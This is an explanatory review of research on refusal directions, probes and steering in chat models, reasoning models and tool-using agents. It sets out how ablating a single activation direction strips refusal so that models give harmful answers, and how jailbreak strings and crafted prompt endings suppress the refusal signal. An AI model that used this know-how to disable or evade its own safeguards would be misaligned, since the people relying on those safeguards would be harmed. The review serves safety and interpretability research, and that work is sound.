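# Refusal directions, honesty probes and trait vectors re-tested in reasoning models and agents

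## How a behaviour is tied to a direction inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each new word, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers study to learn how the model produces its output. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups reported that some behaviours and traits of chat models, which answer a message straight away in text, each seemed to correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. These included refusal of harmful requests, honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a range of character traits. Anyone with access to a model's weights could measure how far a prompt's activations lay along such a direction, and could push them along it to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The best-known case is refusal, which *Refusal in Language Models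 Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced to one direction in each of 13 open chat models.

The findings matter for safety because a monitor can check for dishonesty while the model runs if a direction tracks it, and anyone with the model's weights can switch off refusal if it depends on one direction. Both inferences come from experiments on models that answered immediately and only in text. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and many act through tools such as databases and payment systems, so researchers have repeated the experiments on them.

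### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

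x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why a direction found at one layer can matter at many others.

The position of a token matters too. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and that the model predicts its next word from the final layer at the last token. When a question follows a passage, anything the model has computed about the passage must reach the answer through later tokens. In a chat prompt, very few tokens separate the end of the user's request from the first word of the reply, and most of them are formatting markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.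 Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at these tokens.

### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The usual recipe is a difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. They computed one such vector for every layer and every token after the request, then kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else in the model. So they chose the direction for its effects as well as for how well it separated the two sets.

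Suppose the residual stream had two numbers per token, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Dividing r by its length, 2, gives the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0).

Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

For a prompt at (2.5, 0.8), the product r̂·x is 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 times r̂ leaves (0, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, which stops later layers from adding the direction back.

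Ablation has moved the prompt to 0 along the first axis, where neither set is centred; the harmless average is at 1. In a real model, this shift can itself do damage. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that plain ablation in Google's Gemma 3 27B turned at least a quarter of the outputs into repetitive or meaningless text. It got coherent output only after removing the model's average activation from the direction before ablating.

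Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, a prompt at the harmless average (1, 1) moves to (3, 1), the harmful average. A negative α pushes the other way. Steering shifts every prompt by the same amount, so it keeps the differences between prompts, whereas ablation erases those differences along r. The natural size of the push depends on the gap between harmful and benign prompts, which ranged from 7 in Mistral 7B to roughly 18,500 in Gemma across the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. A steering strength therefore means little without the model's scale.

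### Reading a property with a probe

Some studies only read the activations. Their tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes the residual stream as input and predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, gives the linear form as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. In logistic regression, the usual choice, g squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference-in-means vector can serve as a probe as well: take r·x as the score.

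Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Say two harmful prompts score 3 and 2, and two harmless prompts score 2.5 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if giving a model tools raised every score by 10, the AUROC among prompts with tools would not change, but an alarm set at the old threshold would go off constantly.

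A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the property the probe detects. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributed this to researchers training and freezing the model before fitting the probe separately to a different task. The experiments he reviewed gave mixed results. Elazar and colleagues found that removing an easily detected grammatical property from a language model's representations could have little effect on its performance. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still detect it. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement by nudging its activations in the direction a probe indicated, which suggests that this model did use what the probe had found.

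In a recent study, Laubrock tested six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, asking them whether statements with and without a "not" were true. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Before that training, several models gave answers that did not reflect this information, and the training fixed the problem. The models already contained the information, so the training changed how it reached their answers.

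Geometry is another reason the best direction for reading can differ from the best one for steering. If the two numbers in the earlier example tend to rise and fall together within each set, with variance 1 each and covariance 0.5, the direction that separates the sets best changes from (2, 0) to (2, −1). Subtracting some of the second number cancels noise that it shares with the first, and if both sets follow a normal distribution, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.95. But pushing a prompt along (2, −1) also lowers its second number, even though the two sets have the same average for that number. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three chat models by trying a range of directions between the two extremes. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference in means than the best probing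 direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering with a probe's direction may therefore work poorly because of the choice of vector, and not because the concept is absent.

### Four claims that a re-test can check

"Refusal is a direction" packs several claims together, and they can fail separately.

1. **Reading.** The score along the direction predicts the property on new examples. AUROC measures this.
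2. **Removal.** Ablating the direction makes the behaviour go away, for instance by cutting the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.
3. **Addition.** Adding the direction produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, such as refusal of a harmless question.
4. **Sparing.** The intervention leaves the model's other abilities alone.

When Arditi and colleagues called their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, they meant that removing it stops the model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse. The claim that these changes leave the model's other abilities intact is easy to overlook, but the first two claims lose most of their meaning without it, because a model that outputs gibberish also doesn't refuse.

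Researchers check whether an intervention spares the model's other behaviour by looking at ordinary test scores, the share of broken outputs, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the intervention changes the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text (zero means no change). Sadeghi and Becker held the KL divergence fixed when they compared directions, so that no direction could score better merely by disturbing the model more. Another useful check is to ablate or add a random direction and see whether the behaviour changes anyway.

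Whether the refusal direction "works" in the five models that Gupta and colleagues studied depends on which of the four tests is used. In all five, a low score along the direction predicted unsafe tool calls, with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. On plain chat requests, removing the direction cut refusal of harmful requests in Command R 7B from 68% to 33%, but raised it in Qwen3-14B from 78% to 94%. Adding the direction at its natural size made Qwen3-14B refuse a third of benign requests and Mistral 7B none. On sparing, only Command R's direction stayed within the limit on KL divergence that Arditi and colleagues had set.

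### What changes in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, between the prompt and the final answer, and this can run to many paragraphs. In a chat model without a chain of thought, the choice between refusing and complying has to happen where the prompt ends and the reply begins. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that in a reasoning model the choice can happen before the chain of thought begins, anywhere inside it, or when the model moves from reasoning to the answer.

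Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which complicates the usual method of computing a direction because researchers must choose which tokens to average over. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the whole chain of thought, and the two were rather different. The chain of thought also provides a second way to influence the answer. Each sentence of reasoning becomes input for everything the model writes after it, so a change to the activations can still affect the answer through the text once it is no longer being applied. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one such model depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning.

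Reasoning models also differ in how they learned to reason. Small open models, whose internals outsiders can study, often learn through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the written output of a large one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its Qwen-based counterpart were both trained this way on about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through a round of safety training, but its developer documents none for the two distilled models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B likewise got its reasoning from a much larger Qwen3 model.

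In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason this way, then trained it to reason over written safety rules, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. In the first stage of that method, the model practises recalling the rules and applying them in its chain of thought. In the second, a judge model supplies a reward that takes safety into account. Refusal probably looks different inside such a model than inside a student model that has copied the wording of another model's reasoning, but the two are hard to compare when they also differ in size and design.

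### What changes in an agent

An agent is a model that can call tools. Gupta and colleagues studied the simplest kind, a model that receives a request and a list of tools and either answers in text or issues a single structured call, with no memory and no planning. A fuller agent carries out the call, reads the result as new text and goes on to the next step, perhaps dozens of times.

When a model has tools, the output that matters is an action. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a refusal in conversation tells the user that something should not happen, but with tools attached it must also prevent the executable call. Arditi and colleagues could count a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase of apology. A tool call contains no such phrase, so Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 fixed rules that check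 each call's name and contents, for example to catch a transfer that lacks the required authorisation. A model that calls no tool passes these rules whether it recognised the danger or simply failed to act.

Most of the models in these two tool studies could not reason at length or had extended reasoning switched off. Results on tool use and results on reasoning therefore come largely from different experiments, and neither set establishes what happens in an agent that reasons before it acts.

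### Reusing a direction and recomputing it

"Transfer" can refer to two different experiments. One applies the vector from the older setting, unchanged, in the new one. The other reuses only the method, collecting the new model's activations on new prompts and subtracting one set from another to compute a new vector.

A direction can be reused only where the two settings share a vector space, as when one model faces two kinds of prompt, or when a model is compared with a version of it that has had further training. Even then, the old direction can still separate the two classes while differing from one computed in the new setting. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness from conversational prompts and applied it unchanged to tool prompts in eight models. It still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913, but its cosine similarity with the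 direction recomputed from the tool prompts was only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. To distinguish the two sets, the old direction only needs their averages to lie far enough apart along it relative to the scatter, and many different directions can meet that condition.

Some kinds of further training probably move a direction more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took successive versions of the open Olmo models and compared probes that detect whether a model is being tested. The probe directions from the assistant and reasoning versions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the direction from the original model, before any assistant training, was only 0.72 for the smaller Olmo and 0.83 for the larger. This result covers one property in one model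 family, but it suggests that training a model to reason can leave a direction set by earlier training almost unchanged.

Directions must be translated before they can be used in an unrelated model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between pairs of models on neutral text and used it to transfer directions from one model to the other. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 pairs, but nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

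Most re-tests compute a new direction in the new model. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for refusal, and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) did it for character traits in a reasoning model, averaging only over the tokens after the reasoning. This is a weaker test of transfer than reusing the old vector, because any two sets of prompts with different average activations yield a difference in means, and the experimenter can choose the layer, tokens and examples again. If the new vector works, the method has transferred, but the old vector might not have worked. A failure also doesn't prove that the direction is gone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a trait for which the standard method found no usable direction in a model, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned version worked.

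Gupta and colleagues took a middle course by recomputing the refusal direction for each model on chat prompts and then reusing it unchanged once that model had tools. If a monitor still works when reused, a developer can move it from last year's chat model to its successor without changing it. Otherwise, the developer has to recompute it from new labelled examples of the behaviour it is supposed to catch, which are hard to get for rare behaviours such as deliberate deception.

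## The single refusal direction in chat models

Later studies re-test the refusal result from Arditi and colleagues, who examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from five families: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Yi, two of Google's Gemma, three of Meta's Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. The developers of Qwen and Yi had taught their models to refuse by fine-tuning them on examples, while Google and Meta had used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models trained by either method.

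### How the researchers chose the direction

A model with 32 layers and five formatting tokens after the request yields 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests that they had kept out of the averages. Generating full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they took a shortcut. Chat models open their refusals with a few stock words (Gemma's begin with "I", as in "I cannot"), so the probability P of those words approximates the probability of a refusal. The score is the log-odds:

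score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A score of zero means even odds of refusal, and a positive score means refusal is more likely than not. They picked the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average score on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero. The candidate had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output may just represent the word "I", and ablating it would only stop the model from writing that word. Ablating the candidate also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1.

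The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the same next token:

D = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the unmodified model, q(t) is its probability after ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a model might open its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 80% of the time and with something else 20% of the time. If ablation changes the split to 60/40, D is about 0.09 and the direction passes. If the split becomes 50/50, D is about 0.19 and the direction fails. The limit therefore allows a visible shift in how replies begin. It also covers only the first token of the reply, averaged over 32 prompts, so a direction could pass and still do damage later in the reply. This matters more in a model that writes pages of reasoning after the first token.

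The selected direction came from the last token of the prompt in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama 3 models it came from the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens earlier. The best layer ranged from a quarter of the way through the network (Llama 2 70B) to just over three-quarters (Qwen 72B). A researcher who copies the layer and token from one model to another can therefore easily miss the direction. Some of the selected directions only narrowly met the selection criteria. In Llama 2 13B, the KL divergence was 0.092. In Llama 3 70B, the average score after addition was 0.126, which corresponds to only slightly better than even odds of refusing a harmless request.

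### What removing and adding it did

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablation lowered their refusal rates and produced unsafe replies. Arditi and colleagues counted refusal phrases and also had a separate safety classifier judge each reply, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

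The most informative results come from HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests. The researchers compared models on these requests before and after permanently removing the direction. They ran the altered models with and without the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

| Model | Harmful answers, unmodified | Direction removed, system prompt kept | Direction removed, no system prompt |
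|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and with that prompt the two larger Llama 2 models stayed almost entirely safe even after the refusal direction was removed. The same prompt barely protected Qwen 7B, where the rate of unsafe replies fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%, so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the result. Llama 2 apparently had some other way to turn written instructions into safe replies. Even in the original study, then, the direction was necessary for refusal only under some conditions.

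The altered models kept most of their general abilities, losing less than 1% on average across standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some loss there would be expected from removing refusal, because the questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, where the cautious answer is often also the correct one.

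### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction computed from the contrast could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and called their vector a refusal direction only because of its effect on the models' behavior.

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires requests that a model misjudges, meaning harmful ones it answers and harmless ones it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for correctly refused and correctly answered requests, then checked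 which average the misjudged requests were closer to.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused grouped with other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, requests instead grouped by whether the model answered or refused them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. The few tokens in between seem to matter for the decision to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues deleted them from the prompt, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

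A difference in means at each position gives one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. Either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, with refusal rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in the other two models.

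Zhao and colleagues then compared the two directions in a behavioural test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". This shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm, because refusals can also begin with "No". If the direction raised the model's estimate of harm and also made "No" more likely, the two effects could cancel and leave the answer unchanged.

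The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B that adding a nonsense string to harmful requests lowered activation along the refusal direction to the level seen with harmless requests, though they tested only one such string. In the three models Zhao and colleagues studied, such strings and jailbreak templates also suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 examples of compliance made it answer harmful requests but hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

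A monitor that reads harmfulness could therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, but results so far are uneven. Among persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, such a monitor flagged 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, flagged 18%. Among template jailbreaks that had worked against the same model, the monitor flagged 54% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 91%.

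### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as a question with a missing attachment or a request to draw a picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of request in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

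The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and needless refusals of harmless prompts were nearly orthogonal (−0.06). Directions recomputed from fresh prompts in the same category had a similarity of 0.95 or above, so sampling noise does not explain such gaps.

Yet adding any of the eleven made Gemma refuse. At the highest strength, it refused 98–100% of harmful requests and 88–100% of benign ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, so lower strengths give a better comparison. At strength 30, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56–82% of benign requests, while the four non-safety directions made it refuse only 38–40%. The non-safety directions mostly needed a higher strength to produce similar refusal rates. For example, the direction for questions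 that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful and 66% of benign requests at strength 60, while the crime direction produced rates of 98% and 66% at strength 30.

The wording of the replies did change with the direction used. With the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied that it did not understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI without feelings. With the safety directions, its replies referred to law and morality.

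Removal separated the categories more sharply. Gemma still refused 0–15% of harmful requests after a safety direction was ablated, compared with 34–45% after a non-safety direction was ablated. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 35–64%, whichever of the eleven directions was ablated. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal, but their procedure may also have contributed. They fixed the token and a middle layer in advance, whereas Arditi and colleagues had searched all candidates and, for the closely related Llama 3 8B, chose a different token and an earlier layer. These choices alone could make two studies of the same model disagree.

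The baseline refusal rate is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues built their test so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful and half of the benign requests, but they report that unsteered Llama refused 44% of the harmful requests and 26% of the benign ones. This makes the effects of weak steering and of ablation in Llama hard to estimate, though it hardly affects the comparison between directions.

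### How different directions can have the same effect

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 1. A harmless prompt sits at (0, 0) and a harmful one at (4, 0). The unit vectors a = (0.71, 0.71) and b = (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles. Adding 2a to the harmless prompt moves it to about (1.4, 1.4), and adding 2b moves it to about (1.4, −1.4). The model refuses in both cases, but if the second number controls tone, the two refusals will differ in tone.

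Both vectors are partly aligned with the refusal direction. In general, if the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction is c, a steering step of size α moves the model's activations αc along that direction. A vector with a smaller c needs a larger α to have the same effect, which fits the weaker effect of the non-safety directions in Gemma. Once α is large enough to move every prompt past the refusal threshold, the vectors' effects can no longer be distinguished.

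Unlike addition, ablation removes refusal completely only if the vector is close to the refusal axis. Removing a from the harmful prompt takes it from (4, 0) to (2, −2), and the first number is still above 1, so the model still refuses. For a prompt on the refusal axis, ablation leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the original distance, which is half in this case. This difference between addition and ablation would explain why directions for incomplete or unsupported requests could induce refusal in Gemma but not abolish it. It also means that a successful addition is only weak evidence that a researcher has found the direction the model normally uses.

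Joad and colleagues looked for what the categories of refusal share using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a few features from a large dictionary, here 16,384. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered benign ones. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. Steering with the top-ranked features also induced refusal, while random sets had weaker and less regular effects. The overlap probably overstates how much the categories share, because the benign prompts for most of them came from the same pool.

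### Refusal as a region

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that pass the removal and addition tests. They started from a random vector, rather than a difference in means, and adjusted it step by step until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablation changed replies to harmless requests as little as possible. The resulting vectors had smaller side effects than the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with a fall to 52.8 for the difference in means.

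They then searched for several vectors at once, all at right angles, such that every mixture of them also controls refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The set of such mixtures is a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. They sampled 256 vectors from each cone and found that more of them worked poorly as the number of dimensions increased, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

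The two-number example cannot account for this. If five vectors at right angles leaned equally towards one refusal axis, ablating any one of them would leave at least 80% of the refusal signal. The explanation must involve interactions between layers, which Wollschläger and colleagues measured. When they ablated, throughout the network, a refusal vector at right angles to the ordinary one, the ordinary direction also weakened in later layers, although the ablation does not change it directly. Later layers compute their output from earlier activations, so removing one vector can weaken another even when the two are at right angles.

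The researchers therefore set a stricter requirement, that ablating either vector must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met it. Each was weaker than the last, but all did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better with each direction added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the ordinary direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this improvement, which suggests that those vectors carried the same signal while the new ones were partly separate.

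It is hard to say how separate these directions are. The researchers trained the new vectors on replies they had produced by ablating or adding the ordinary direction, so every vector learned to imitate the same intervention. This kind of search can also find vectors that control refusal even if the model doesn't use them on real prompts. One result suggests that the model does use at least one of the independent directions. When the researchers crafted prompt endings that suppressed it, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time.

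Informal replications offer some further support. In one, run on a single laptop with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, removing one direction was not enough in the 8B and 14B versions, but removing several lowered refusal. This evidence is thin because the work is not peer-reviewed, other language models graded the answers, and the check on general ability used only 100 questions. Model size can't fully explain the result, since removing one direction was enough in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model of an earlier generation. Newer safety training or a less thorough search for the direction may also explain it, or the fact that Qwen3 reasons before it answers, since ablation is often weaker in that setting.

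### What a re-test has to show

The claim that chat models have a single refusal direction holds only in a narrow sense. In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, one direction was enough to switch most refusals off and on. They called their paper an existence proof, and the discovery of other working directions does not contradict it. One can picture refusal as a sum of several contributions that has to pass a threshold. Removing the largest contribution may bring the sum below the threshold even though the others remain. The claim does not hold if it means that refusal has only one direction, that this direction is the model's concept of harm, or that it covers every reason for declining.

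A re-test of the original finding in a reasoning model or an agent therefore has to establish four things:

1. Ablating one direction makes the model comply with most of the harmful requests it used to refuse, and the output is harmful in substance and not merely free of apologies. The chat baseline is 75–84% harmful answers for Qwen and, without a system prompt, 61–80% for Llama 2.
2. Adding the same direction at its natural size makes refusal of harmless requests more likely than not. Because so many vectors can do this when pushed hard, the result counts for little without the strength used and a comparison with random vectors.
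3. Ablation keeps the KL divergence on harmless requests below 0.1 and costs about a point or less on ordinary tests, TruthfulQA aside. In a reasoning model or an agent, the check should extend past the first token to the reasoning, the answer and any tool calls.
4. The researchers searched across layers and tokens before concluding that no direction works, since the best position varied widely even among chat models.

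## Where four reasoning models decide to refuse

A reasoning model can decide to refuse at the end of the prompt or at many points in its output. Yamaguchi and colleagues, including Arditi, therefore began their re-test by examining where in the output four open reasoning models settle on refusing or complying. They then computed refusal directions and ablated them.

Three of the four models learned to reason by distillation: Qwen3-8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama 8B and the other on Qwen 7B. Only GPT-OSS-20B learned by reinforcement learning, so any comparison between the two methods depends on that one model.

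### Fixing the chain of thought

Reasoning models sample their output, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Yamaguchi and colleagues used this variation to test whether the chain of thought affects whether a model refuses. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers. The main set held 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public tests. For the variance test alone, they added 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set that their answers hardly varied.

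A grading model scored each answer with StrongREJECT, a published rubric that runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed and convincing harmful answer:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is graded 0 or 1, and specificity and convincingness are each graded from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse, with specificity 0.25 and convincingness 0.5, scores 0.375. The grader saw the prompt and the final answer but not the chain of thought. To save money, the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, so one of the four models graded its own answers. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores differed slightly from those of GPT-4o-mini, the rubric's usual grader.

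Suppose a model writes two chains, and every answer from the first refuses and scores 0, while every answer from the second complies and scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers, the largest possible, but 0 within each chain, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. If each chain instead led to equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers, the standard deviation would be 0.5 both within each chain and across all the answers, and the chain would make no difference.

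| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain cut the spread by roughly half in the two R1 distillations, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B.

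Sample size accounts for part of the fall in spread. Five answers show less spread on average than 25 do, even when the chain has no effect. If a model complied one time in ten regardless of its chain, the measured spread would still fall by roughly a third, which is close to the figure for Qwen3-8B. Individual prompts give firmer evidence of an effect for two of the other models. On one request, five chains from the distilled Llama led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers sampled from any one chain scored the same. On a borderline request, the averages for GPT-OSS-20B were 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. These splits would be very unlikely if the chain did not affect the answer.

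The test compares only runs of the same prompt, which all start from identical activations at the end of the prompt. Those activations can explain why some prompts almost always draw a refusal, but not why one run refuses and another complies. GPT-OSS-20B had an average spread of just 0.045 per prompt, so on most prompts it reached much the same outcome whatever reasoning it wrote.

### Where in the chain the outcome settles

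Yamaguchi and colleagues next cut chains of thought after each sentence and had the model complete them ten times from each cut, a resampling method that Bogdan and colleagues had developed for mathematical reasoning. If five of the ten continuations from the first cut end in refusal and all ten from the second cut do, the second sentence settled the outcome.

The first sentence of the chain of thought was often enough to determine whether the distilled Llama would refuse, while in GPT-OSS-20B the balance between refusing and complying shifted gradually over the chain.

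The researchers tested the first sentence directly by placing a chosen opening at the start of the distilled Llama's chain and letting the model continue 15 times. Openings that differed by a few words and meant nearly the same thing led to opposite outcomes. For one request, the average score was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another.

They then gave the same openings to the distilled Qwen, which has a different base model but the same teacher, and it scored 0.92 and 0.06 on those two openings. The paper's appendix gives results for 23 openings across five requests. Both models scored on the same side of 0.5 for 19 of them. For the other four, the distilled Llama's own responses were mixed, with averages between 0.32 and 0.48. The distilled Qwen was more compliant, scoring higher on 15 of the 23.

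A shared teacher is a plausible explanation, since both students copied their opening phrases from DeepSeek-R1, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers moved openings in only one direction and did not test them on DeepSeek-R1. A model with a different teacher might also respond to the same sentences in the same way.

They explain the gap between the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B similarly. A student model trained to imitate finished reasoning chains may learn the style of deliberation without learning to use it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that changes the result. This remains a conjecture because the two models also differ in size and safety training. If it is right, it is a problem for much of the open research on reasoning models, which uses small distilled models whose refusals may depend on the first sentence in a way that other models' refusals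 do not.

### How much the prompt has already settled

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached an almost opposite conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which studied two of the same models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, along with Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. Probes along the prompt itself predicted refusal weakly over most of its length and much better near the end, close to where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction in chat models.

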